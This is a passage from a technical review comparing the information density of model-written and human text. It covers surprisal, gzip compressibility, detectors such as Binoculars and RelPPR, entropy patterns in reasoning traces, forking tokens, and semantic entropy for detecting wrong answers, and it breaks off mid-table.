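Cekini and colleagues controlled for topic by comparing each article with its own rewrite. They took ten articles from each of 50 authors and told a language model to rewrite each one without adding or omitting anything of substance. The model refused four of the 500 requests. Measured with OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the rewrites averaged 6.5% less surprisal per token than the originals.

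However, the rewrites' words were 6.1% longer on average and less common in English, and a standard score for lexical diversity rose by 31.8%. This is consistent with the lower surprisal, because a rare word can be easy to predict in context. For example, "photosynthesis" is uncommon in English as a whole but easy to predict after "Plants turn sunlight into energy through".

Longer and rarer words tend to slow readers down, while predictable words speed them up. To estimate the net effect, Cekini and colleagues trained a model on eye-tracking data to predict reading times. It predicted 233.4 milliseconds per word for the rewrites and 229.9 for the originals, an average increase of 1.6%. Because the rewrites were 2.7% shorter, their predicted total reading time was 1.2% lower.

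These reading times are predictions, since nobody timed people reading the articles. In tests on other texts, the predicted time per word was off by about 15 milliseconds on average, more than four times the predicted difference between rewrites and originals. Averaging over 496 pairs reduces random errors, but it would not remove a systematic one, such as overestimating the extra time long words take to read.

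The same rewrites can count as thinner or denser depending on the measure. They had less surprisal per token, but their average length also fell from 511 to 496 words. If they kept all the facts, as the prompt required, they contained about 3% more facts per word.

Lower surprisal also doesn't prove that the writer has lower entropy, because surprisal depends on how well the scoring model fits the source. Language models learn from similar data in similar ways, so a scoring model may fit another model's writing better than a person's. If the scoring model memorised the human text during training, however, that text's surprisal will be too low, and the gap between human and model text will look smaller than it is.

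### Compressibility

The three gzip studies in the table all divide the compressed size by the original size, so their disagreement doesn't come from different definitions of the compression ratio. Opposite definitions can make two studies seem to disagree. *Llamazip* (2025), for example, divides the original size by the compressed size, so a higher value means more compressible text. By that definition, Creanga and Dinu's ratios would be about 1.85 for human text and 1.70 for model text.

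A text can be predictable to a language model and still compress poorly with gzip, partly because the two detect different regularities. A list of the twelve months, for example, contains few repeated strings, so gzip barely shortens it, but a language model can predict nearly every word after "January, February".

Creanga and Dinu's figures imply that a gzip file is roughly three times as large as GPT-2's probabilities would require. Their gzip ratios correspond to about 4.3 bits per character for human text and 4.7 for model text, if each character takes one byte. Their GPT-2 perplexities correspond to about 5.3 bits per token for human text and 4.9 for model text, or between 1.2 and 1.8 bits per character if a token has three to four characters. Differences in vocabulary can therefore outweigh differences in predictability when density is measured with gzip.

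Creanga and Dinu suggest that models choose safe continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do. In their data, the ratio of distinct verbs to all verbs was 0.762 for model text and 0.572 for human text. Cekini and colleagues' rewrites also combined high lexical diversity with low surprisal.

This account explains how perplexity and compressibility can differ within one study, but not why the other gzip studies found model text *more* compressible. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, text by the GPT models also had relatively high lexical diversity but compressed better than human text. The repetition must therefore lie more in phrasing and structure than in single words. The study found a similar pattern in 9,279 articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes partly by revising Wikipedia. The Grokipedia versions used a wider spread of words than the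 Wikipedia originals but were more compressible.

Length probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Short texts compress badly and have a higher share of distinct words because there is less room for repetition. Creanga and Dinu don't report matching their texts for length, and the model texts averaged fewer verbs (50.2, versus 61.6 in the human texts), which suggests they were shorter.

Data from Pudasaini and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect of length. Human texts in COLING average about 1,500 characters and have a ratio of 0.591, while those in PAN and Ghostbuster average over 3,500 characters and have ratios of 0.489 and 0.485. If length caused this whole difference, a text with 19% fewer words would have a ratio about 0.02 higher, which is roughly half the 0.046 gap that Creanga and Dinu found. The effect of length may be smaller, since the collections also differ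 in genre.

In all three of Pudasaini and colleagues' collections, the model texts were shorter on average than the human texts but still had lower ratios. Length therefore can't explain their result, and comparing texts of equal length would probably widen the gap.

Genre and the choice of model also matter. Human texts in COLING had a higher ratio than Creanga and Dinu's model texts, so a threshold set on one collection could fail completely on another. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* compared Reddit posts with posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found the agents' short posts slightly less compressible than the human ones. Among the longer continuations, text from the Llama models fell between GPT text and human text on several measures of regularity.

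A classifier that combines many such features can do well on one collection and badly on the next. The best one that Pudasaini and colleagues trained and tested on the PAN collection reached an F1 score of 97.3 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are model-written with the share of model-written texts that are flagged. The classifier still flagged 6% of the human texts, and classifiers of this kind did much worse on text from other collections or models. The most useful features also changed from one collection to another.

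### Average surprisal and Binoculars

The simplest detector scores a text with a language model and flags it as model-written if its average surprisal is low. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) illustrates this with 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4-Turbo, all scored by GPT-2. GPT-4-Turbo's essays clustered at a lower average surprisal, while the human essays were more spread out.

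Such a detector usually doesn't have the prompt, which may have asked for something unusual. A standard example is a request for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The scoring model gives this combination of words a low probability, so the answer has high surprisal and can pass for human writing.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) addresses this problem with a second model. Its Binoculars score divides the text's average surprisal under one model, q, by the average cross-entropy between another model, p, and q at the same positions:

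B = −Σ log q(xₜ) / −Σ Σ p(v) log q(v)

The outer sums run over the positions in the text, and the inner sum in the denominator runs over every token v in the vocabulary. As *VietBinoculars* (2025) explains, the denominator is a baseline for the text's own surprisal. An odd topic can raise both the surprisal and the baseline, so the ratio for a model-written text should stay low.

Suppose p is the first toy model and q is the second, so their cross-entropy is 2.25 bits at every position. The text ACB has an average surprisal of 2.67 bits under q, so its score is 2.67/2.25 ≈ 1.19. AAD has an average surprisal of 1.67 bits, so its score is 0.74. The lower score means AAD looks more like model-written text.

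Binoculars' results depend on which two models the researcher chooses, so *SPADE* (2026) tests it with three pairs. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUROC ranged from 0.472 to 0.827 across nine choices of scoring models on text by OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues also found that Binoculars works less well when the writing model follows an instruction than when it continues a text. On most of their datasets, instructions lowered the cross-entropy between the two scoring models but hardly changed the text's surprisal. If the surprisal stays at 2 bits while the cross-entropy falls from 2.5 to 2.1 bits, the score rises from 0.80 to 0.95, closer to the values for human text. The cross-entropy can fall because p's next-token predictions have lower entropy or because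 they are closer to q's.

### What an AUROC of 0.217 implies

Creanga and Dinu report that Binoculars reached an accuracy of only 50.3% in their setting, with an AUROC of 0.217. The accuracy suggests that the detector does no better than chance, but chance would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Here, a random model-written text ranked above a random human one in only 21.7% of pairs. Creanga and Dinu don't name the two scoring models.

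An AUROC of 0.217 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 texts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.217 would be almost seven standard deviations below 0.5. The score therefore separates the two kinds of text but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.783.

The simplest explanation is a sign error. Binoculars gives human text higher scores than model text, so *CrisisFake* (2026) and *DACTYL* (2025) reverse the sign before ranking texts by how likely they are to be model-written. Suppose two human texts score 0.95 and 1.05, and two model texts score 0.80 and 1.00. Without the reversal, the model text ranks higher in only one of the four human-model pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 instead of 0.75.

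A sign error alone would not explain the 50.3% accuracy, because a reversed score with a well-placed threshold would be right much less than half the time. Accuracy would be close to 50% if the sample contained equal numbers of human and model texts and the threshold put nearly all of them on the same side.

The ranking could also really be reversed for these texts. Wang and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT, a related method that uses the difference between cross-entropy and surprisal instead of their ratio. Its AUROC on OLMo's text was 0.230 with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the scoring model, and up to 0.825 with other scoring models. So an unsuitable pair of models could have produced Creanga and Dinu's result without a sign error.

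Repeating the test with named models and a stated sign would distinguish these explanations. If the reversal is real, the reversed rule would still need testing on new texts, because the researchers would have chosen its direction after seeing the results.

### Fluctuations in entropy

Detectors can also use how information varies along a text, but researchers disagree about whether models or people spread it more evenly. Basani and Chen found that surprisal varied less within GPT-4-Turbo's essays than within human ones, and argue that models spread information too evenly. By contrast, Wang and colleagues argue that people keep the flow of information steady, in line with the uniform information density hypothesis, while a model's uncertainty peaks at a few decisive tokens.

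Wang and colleagues' detector, RelPPR, measures how far the peaks in token entropy stand out. The scoring model calculates the entropy at each position, and a peak is any position with a higher entropy than both its neighbours. To find a peak's prominence, the program looks in each direction for the lowest entropy before the next higher point, or before the end of the text if there is none. It then subtracts the larger of these two minimums from the height of the peak. RelPPR adds up the prominences, divides by the number of tokens L, and divides again by the mean entropy:

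RelPPR = (Σ prominence / L) / mean entropy

Suppose the entropies at five positions are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 1 bits. The peak of 3 bits has a prominence of 1 bit, because entropy falls only to 2 bits before the higher peak. The peak of 4 bits has a prominence of 3 bits. The prominences add up to 4 bits, or 0.8 bits per token, and dividing by the mean entropy of 2.2 bits gives a RelPPR of about 0.36. The flatter series 2, 2.5, 2, 2.5, 2 has the same mean but a RelPPR of only 0.09. A higher value counts as evidence of model-written text.

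The main test used text by five models with 7 to 119 billion parameters, across seven datasets of news, encyclopedia articles, stories and answers to questions. The detectors had no access to the prompts, and Wang and colleagues cut each pair of human and model texts to the same number of tokens, usually 200. With the small model Qwen3.5-2B for scoring, RelPPR had the highest average AUROC of all the methods tested.

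The ranking changed with the scoring model, as this table of AUROCs shows. The middle row covers only text by OLMo 3.1 32B. The last row covers text by four models, and the detectors could use the model that wrote each text.

| Scoring model | Mean entropy | Mean surprisal | Binoculars | RelPPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.812 | 0.772 | 0.599 | 0.871 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.827 | 0.602 |
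| The writing model | 0.740 | 0.838 | 0.900 | 0.727 |

RelPPR was best with seven of the nine scoring models tested on OLMo's text, so Falcon-7B is an exception. But someone with a text of unknown origin can't know in advance which scoring model will suit it. Access to the writing model favoured Binoculars, probably because the writing model gives its own text a much higher probability than its partner does.

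RelPPR also did poorly on short answers to biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.563, compared with 0.703 for mean entropy alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that human writing full of specialised terms has fluctuations like those of model text, and warn that people who write technical texts may face more false accusations. The answers were also only about 33 tokens long, and shorter texts were harder for all the detectors.

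The results give only limited support to the idea that human writing is smoother. Without the division by mean entropy, the peaks had an average AUROC of only 0.597. On answers to general questions it was 0.461, so human text had slightly larger peaks there. Much of RelPPR's success therefore comes from the lower mean entropy of model text, which makes peaks of the same size larger relative to the mean. RelPPR still did better than mean entropy alone on six of the seven datasets, so the peaks do add some information.

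The division also helps explain the disagreement with Basani and Chen. They used variance, which isn't adjusted for average surprisal, so model text can vary less than human text in absolute terms but more relative to its average. Basani and Chen also measured the surprisal of the tokens that appeared, while Wang and colleagues measured the entropy before each token.

### How far the findings generalise

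Lower surprisal per token is the most consistent difference between model and human text. It appears in texts by models as different as Bloomz and GPT-5.6 Terra, and it fits the low branching factor of aligned models. Wang and colleagues scored OLMo's text with nine different models. Average surprisal distinguished it from human text with an AUROC of at least 0.67 for eight of them, but was close to chance for Falcon-7B. These results show that model text is more predictable to most language models, but they don't establish that it contains less information.

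Model text compressed better than human text in most comparisons that used longer texts and newer models, but not in Creanga and Dinu's sample or in short social media posts. Whether information density is more even in model text than in human text depends on whether the researcher adjusts for model text's lower average.

None of these measures counts facts. Cekini and colleagues' rewrites suggest that a model can state the facts it is given in slightly fewer words than a journalist, but the prompt specified what the text had to contain. A model that chooses its own content may still add filler, one of the faults editors marked in the slop study.

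## How is information spread through correct and incorrect reasoning?

An average over a whole text does not show where the uncertainty lies. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can have the same average entropy whether it contains a few very uncertain steps or is mildly uncertain throughout. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns of uncertainty, both across steps and at single tokens, that distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

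### Measuring how even a reasoning trace is

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, asked whether good reasoning by models follows the uniform information density hypothesis, according to which people spread information evenly over what they say. They split each reasoning trace into steps at its blank lines and average the token entropies within each step. They then rescale these averages, d, so that the lowest in the trace becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

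d′ᵢ = (dᵢ − min d) / (max d − min d)

The global measure is the variance of the rescaled values over the whole trace. The local measure counts jumps between neighbouring steps. A change Δᵢ = d′ᵢ − d′ᵢ₋₁ is a jump if it is more than τ standard deviations from the average change in that trace. Gwak and colleagues mainly set τ to 3.

Here are two toy traces of five steps. They contain the same entropies in a different order.

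| | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of each step (bits per token) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 |
| Rescaled values | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0, 1, 0.75 |
| Changes | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25, 1, −0.25 |
| Variance | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Jumps (τ = 1.5) | 0 | 1 |

Reordering the steps can change the number of jumps but not the variance. In the second trace, the average change is 0.0625 and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.54, so the rise of 1 is 1.73 standard deviations above average. The example needs a low threshold because none of n changes can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their average. With four changes, the limit is √3 ≈ 1.73, so no change could reach a threshold of 2 or 3.

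Rescaling uses each trace's own range, so a high variance means that many steps lie far apart within that range, however wide or narrow it is. A nearly flat trace with entropies of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46 has the same variance as the first toy trace. A single extreme step can also make a trace count as even. If one of 100 steps has a rescaled value of 1 and the rest have 0, the variance is only about 0.01, compared with 0.25 if half the steps were at each extreme.

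### Smooth from step to step, uneven overall

The first version of Gwak, Son and Kim's *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) mainly tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It used 30 problems from each of two 2025 maths competitions, AIME and HMMT, and the 272 university-level problems in Minerva Math. The longer version added two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its larger model R1, and 30 problems from a third competition, BRUMO.

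In the main experiments of both versions, each model answered every question five times, and the researchers repeated this with three random seeds. For each question, they selected the trace with the highest or lowest score on a measure and checked whether its answer was correct. Selecting a trace at random would achieve the mean accuracy of all the traces, so a useful measure has to do better.

In correct AIME traces, entropy on average fluctuated at first, then settled and fell to almost zero. In incorrect traces, it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional spikes. Gwak and colleagues conclude that successful reasoning is smooth from step to step but uneven overall, and suggest that the model first explores and then commits to an answer.

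The table shows accuracy in percent for the three competitions in the longer version. The "best baseline" is the best of three simpler selection methods: self-certainty, highest confidence and lowest entropy.

| Model | Competition | All traces | Best baseline | Fewest jumps | Most jumps | Highest variance | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME | 40 | 48 | 53 | 27 | 52 | 33 |
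| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BRUMO | 54 | 56 | 56 | 39 | 64 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | HMMT | 24 | 28 | 30 | 18 | 26 | 16 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME | 33 | 36 | 39 | 36 | 37 | 27 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | BRUMO | 40 | 37 | 44 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | HMMT | 20 | 21 | 24 | 20 | 18 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 67 | 63 | 69 | 63 | 70 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | BRUMO | 68 | 71 | 70 | 63 | 61 | 68 |
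| Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 43 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 47 | 41 |

The evidence that correct reasoning is locally smooth is stronger than the evidence that it is globally uneven. In all nine rows, the traces with the fewest jumps were correct more often than those with the most jumps, and more often than the average trace. Traces with high variance were correct more often than those with low variance in only six rows. On Minerva Math, selecting the trace with the fewest jumps improved on the mean accuracy by at most one percentage point.

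The first version also includes two other measures of how unevenly information is spread, the Gini coefficient and Shannon evenness. On AIME, traces with the highest variance were correct 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for those with the lowest. But when ranked by the other two measures, the more even traces were correct more often, by 67.8% to 65.6% and 67.8% to 64.4%. The finding that correct reasoning is globally uneven therefore depends on the choice of measure.

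### Comparison with self-certainty

Selecting the trace with the fewest jumps beat the best baseline in six of the nine rows above, tied in one and lost in two. The tables therefore don't support Gwak and colleagues' claim that their measures consistently outperform selection by confidence or entropy.

Both losses were to self-certainty, a method by Kang, Zhao and Song that ranks the traces by the model's confidence and then takes a weighted vote. Suppose five traces get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, from most to least confident. If the first trace gives the answer 70, the next two give 72, and the last two give answers other than 70 or 72, 72 wins by 7 votes to 5. Self-certainty can therefore use agreement between traces, while the number of jumps depends on one trace alone.

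On HMMT with Qwen3-8B, self-certainty scored 50%, compared with 48% for the fewest jumps. Self-certainty also scored higher on AIME with the two smaller Qwen3 models, by 73% to 69% with 4 billion parameters and by 45% to 41% with 1.7 billion.

The first version also overstates the method's advantage. It reports that selecting the highest variance beat the best baseline by 4.9 points on AIME and 1.6 points on Minerva Math, but these are the gains over mean accuracy (67.3% and 32.6%). The gains over self-certainty, the best baseline on both, were 3.3 and 1.0 points. On HMMT, self-certainty was more accurate, at 46.7% compared with 45.6%.

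One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so many of these differences amount to a problem or two. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, selecting the traces with the fewest jumps averaged 53% on AIME, and selecting by self-certainty averaged 48%. The first method got 17, 14 and 17 answers correct over the three seeds, and the second got 15, 13 and 15. Two of the seeds have identical scores for every selection method in this test, so they may not be independent runs.

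The baseline score differed between the two versions by about as much as the method's advantage over it. Self-certainty with Qwen3-8B scored 68.9% on AIME in the first version and 63% in the longer one, with the same sampling settings. Selecting for the fewest jumps scored 69% in the longer version, six points above that version's baseline but no better than the first version's.

Some results favour the new measures more clearly. With ten traces per question instead of five, choosing the trace with the fewest jumps gave 72% accuracy for Qwen3-8B on AIME, compared with 62% for self-certainty. With three traces, choosing the fewest jumps matched a majority vote for one model and beat it for the other two. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, choosing traces by either new measure raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from a mean of 55% to 62%, while all three baselines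 scored 51%. Overall, the number of jumps seems to be somewhat informative about correctness, but not enough to be reliably better than self-certainty.

### Robustness and possible explanations

Splitting traces at blank lines depends on formatting, so Gwak and colleagues also tried splitting them into blocks of 2,048 tokens. They report that the main pattern persisted. But for each of the three models on each of the three competitions, the traces with the fewest jumps had exactly the same accuracy as those with the most. The √(n − 1) limit probably explains this. A change can exceed three standard deviations only if there are at least 11 changes, which requires 12 blocks, or more than 22,528 tokens. In shorter traces the jump count is always zero, so it can't be used to choose between them.

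A better test is a third way of splitting, at words such as "But" and "Wait". The fewest jumps won in seven of nine comparisons. High variance won in four, tied in two and lost in three.

Gwak and colleagues also varied the jump threshold from 2 to 5 standard deviations, using one seed. For Qwen3-8B on HMMT, the traces with the *most* jumps did better at every threshold, for example 50% versus 37% at a threshold of 3. This contradicts the main result for the same model and competition. The table of these results may contain errors, though, because it gives Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B identical Minerva Math scores at every threshold, although the two models differ in the main results.

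Trace length may also explain the local result. The number of jumps isn't divided by the number of steps, so a longer trace has more opportunities for jumps. If changes followed a bell curve, about 0.27% would fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a 400-step trace would average about one jump and a 100-step trace about a quarter of one. Selecting the trace with the fewest jumps may therefore partly mean selecting a shorter trace. A baseline that selects the shortest trace would be a simple way to test this, but neither version includes one.

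To test whether the pattern itself affects accuracy, Gwak and colleagues told the models to explain their reasoning as if to a listener. This raised the variance by 6% for Qwen3-8B and 11% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and reduced the local measure by 29% and 18%. They associate both changes with correct reasoning, yet accuracy on AIME fell by four points for each model. A drop of about one problem is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that making a trace smoother locally or more uneven overall improves the answer.

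The result also fits poorly with their explanation for the difference between people and models. They argue that people spread information evenly to help their listeners, while a model working through a problem has no listener. Adding an imaginary listener should then have made the traces more even overall, not less. The comparison with people is loose in any case, because research on human language usually measures the surprisal of words rather than the average entropy of paragraphs.

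### Forking tokens

Averaging entropy over a reasoning step can hide a highly uncertain token. In a step of 40 tokens, a single token with an entropy of 2 bits adds only 0.05 bits to the average. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the entropy at each position in more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems.

About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, which means almost no uncertainty, and only 20% were above 0.672. If the unit is the nat, as is usual in such work, 0.672 is close to the entropy of a fair coin toss (0.693). The frequent tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose", which connect steps or introduce assumptions. Those with the lowest were word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking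 tokens" because the reasoning can branch there.

They tested this idea by setting a separate temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672. Lowering the temperature at these forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense.

Part of this contrast follows from how temperature works. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of the unlikely one from 1% to about 9%, and this can happen at four fifths of all positions. If both have a probability of 0.5, changing the temperature has no effect. Lowering the temperature has little effect where the model is already almost certain. The experiment shows that variety at uncertain positions is useful, but not that each of these positions is a decision about how to solve the problem.

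### Training on forking tokens alone

The stronger evidence comes from training. Wang and colleagues modified DAPO, a variant of the reinforcement learning method GRPO, to learn only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They trained three Qwen3 base models on maths problems and tested them on six maths benchmarks, generating 16 answers per question.

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens (%) | Accuracy, top 20% (%) | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% |
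|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Ignoring 80% of the tokens during training did not harm the smallest model and helped the larger two. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 45.6% to 56.7%. That model also did better on coding problems, although its training data was mainly mathematical. By contrast, training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the ignored 80% led to much lower accuracy.

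The 20% share is not a sharp cutoff. For the smallest model, using 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens gave similar results. For the two larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all the tokens was clearly worse.

The low-entropy tokens contribute little because their probabilities are usually close to 1 already. When training makes a chosen token more likely, the gradient on its logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. Most low-entropy tokens would therefore have had little influence even if the researchers had kept them. This doesn't explain why leaving them out improved the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving them out encourages exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher during training. The answers also became longer, so some of the gain may come from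 the extra reasoning.

Training mostly preserved the location of the forks, the positions with the highest entropy. Wang and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter model before and after ordinary DAPO training and found that 86.7% of these positions were the same. The positions that started with the most entropy also tended to gain the most. This differs from the entropy collapse that other researchers report, possibly because DAPO has a looser upper limit on how far each update can raise a token's probability.

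Evidence from other model families is limited. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Learning from forking tokens alone then worked better than learning from all tokens, but they consider this result less convincing because both versions scored low on AIME.

### Are the forks really decisions?

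*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disputes the interpretation of high-entropy tokens as decision points. It identifies "planning tokens" by their function in a solution, such as setting out a strategy, and compares them with the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in this group, but less than 10% of the group were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected only variation in wording or calculation that didn't change the overall approach.

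The exact share depends on how strictly a researcher defines planning. Gwak and colleagues also found entropy peaks hard to interpret in individual traces. The peaks didn't reliably distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, and words such as "But" and "Wait" sometimes appeared more often in correct traces.

This objection doesn't undermine the training results, because restricting training to high-entropy tokens can work even if most of them affect wording, as long as the important decisions are among them. But the objection does make a high-entropy token weak evidence that the model is choosing between different solutions.

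### Peaks in mutual information with the answer

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, not whether the model is getting closer to the correct answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that progress in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They recorded the model's internal vector at each token it wrote, as well as the vector it produced when it read the correct answer, and estimated how strongly the two were related.

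Mutual information is hard to calculate for vectors with thousands of numbers, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

HSIC = E[k(X, X′) k(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[a(X) b(Y)]

Here (X′, Y′) is a second, independent pair, and k measures how similar two values are. The term a(X) is the average similarity of X to other values, and b(Y) is the same for Y. HSIC is high when pairs that are similar in X also tend to be similar in Y.

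HSIC can detect that two variables are related, but its values are not amounts of information in bits. Suppose the kernel k is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. If X is a fair coin toss and Y always equals X, HSIC is 1/2 + 1/4 − 2/4 = 0.25. If X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, it is 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/4 = 0. With four equally likely values instead of two, and Y again equal to X, HSIC falls to 1/4 + 1/16 − 2/16 ≈ 0.19, while the mutual information rises from 1 bit to 2.

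Qian and colleagues define a peak as a value that exceeds the third quartile of the trace by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. If these quartiles are 1 and 2, a peak is any value above 3.5. In six reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of positions. The same rule would flag about 0.35% of values drawn at random from a bell curve, so the model with the fewest peaks had only slightly more than chance would produce. The traces averaged 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests the analysis covered only the beginning of longer solutions.

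The tokens at these peaks were often "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore", which resemble the forking tokens. The peaks were weaker in counterparts of these models that were not specially trained for reasoning.

To connect the peaks with accuracy, Qian and colleagues derive limits on the probability of a wrong answer, P. The upper limit is:

P ≤ ½ (H(Y) − Σ I(Y; hⱼ | earlier vectors))

Y is the correct answer and hⱼ is the model's vector at position j. With four equally likely answers, H(Y) is 2 bits. If the vectors together provide 1.5 bits about the answer, the error rate is at most 25%. But this limit applies only to a predictor that uses the vectors optimally, and a model could fail to use information that its vectors contain. The formula also adds up the *new* information at each position, whereas the peaks come from measuring each position separately, so two high peaks may contain the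 same information.

Qian and colleagues tested the words themselves more directly by preventing models from writing some of those found at peaks. Accuracy on maths problems fell significantly, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. This comparison is fair only if the two sets of tokens were about equally common. "So" and "Wait" occur often in reasoning, whereas a token picked at random from a large vocabulary may never come up.

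They also tried to use the peaks to improve reasoning. Whenever a model wrote one of these words, they passed its internal vector through the same layer a second time. This improved the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME 2024 by 20% in relative terms, which would be about two extra problems for a model that started with ten correct out of 30. Finding a true peak requires the correct answer, which isn't available for a new problem, so the method relies on a list of words collected from earlier problems. The improvement therefore shows that intervening at these words helps, but not that the model had more information about the answer when it wrote them.

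## Can entropy show when a model is wrong?

A language model that lacks a fact can still answer fluently, but its answer may change each time someone asks. High entropy over its answers can therefore indicate error. But entropy can mislead, because it can be high when only the wording varies and low when the model keeps giving the same false answer.

### Semantic entropy

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it words every answer differently. Six answers mean Canberra and four mean Sydney. If each wording counts as a separate outcome with a probability of 1/10, the entropy is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If answers with the same meaning count as one outcome, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is much lower:

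H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

The remaining 2.35 bits are uncertainty about how to phrase each answer. If all ten answers meant Canberra, the entropy over wordings would still be 3.32 bits, but the entropy over meanings would be zero.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the entropy over meanings to detect "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that depend on chance details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

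Their program samples ten answers at a temperature of 1. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculates the entropy. A discrete version, which worked about as well, can be used when the model's probabilities aren't available. It uses the share of answers in each group instead, as in the Canberra example.

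The program can group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in separate groups, although they agree, and so treated the model as uncertain.

In the main test, six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families gave single-sentence answers to five sets of questions, on subjects from trivia to life sciences and arithmetic. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors.

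Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes the same biography several times may cover different facts each time even if it is sure of all of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy over these questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was true.

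### Later tests and the effect of answer length

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many studies decide this with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and count a score below 0.3 as an error. This method penalises long answers. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains all of the reference, but only one of its six words matches. ROUGE combines these two shares, 1 and 1/6, into a score of 2 × 1 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6) ≈ 0.29, so this correct answer counts as wrong.

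*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two ways of judging answers, ROUGE and the language model GPT-4o-mini. When three people checked 200 answers, their verdicts agreed much better with GPT-4o-mini (0.72) than with ROUGE (0.14). Switching from ROUGE to GPT-4o-mini lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral 7B on one question set. The reported drop of 45.9% is relative to the lower value, and the drop relative to the original value is 31%. The average AUROC of semantic entropy changed less, falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

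Answer length predicted whether a model was wrong almost as well as semantic entropy did. The table shows the average AUROC over three question sets, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and five example answers in each prompt.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
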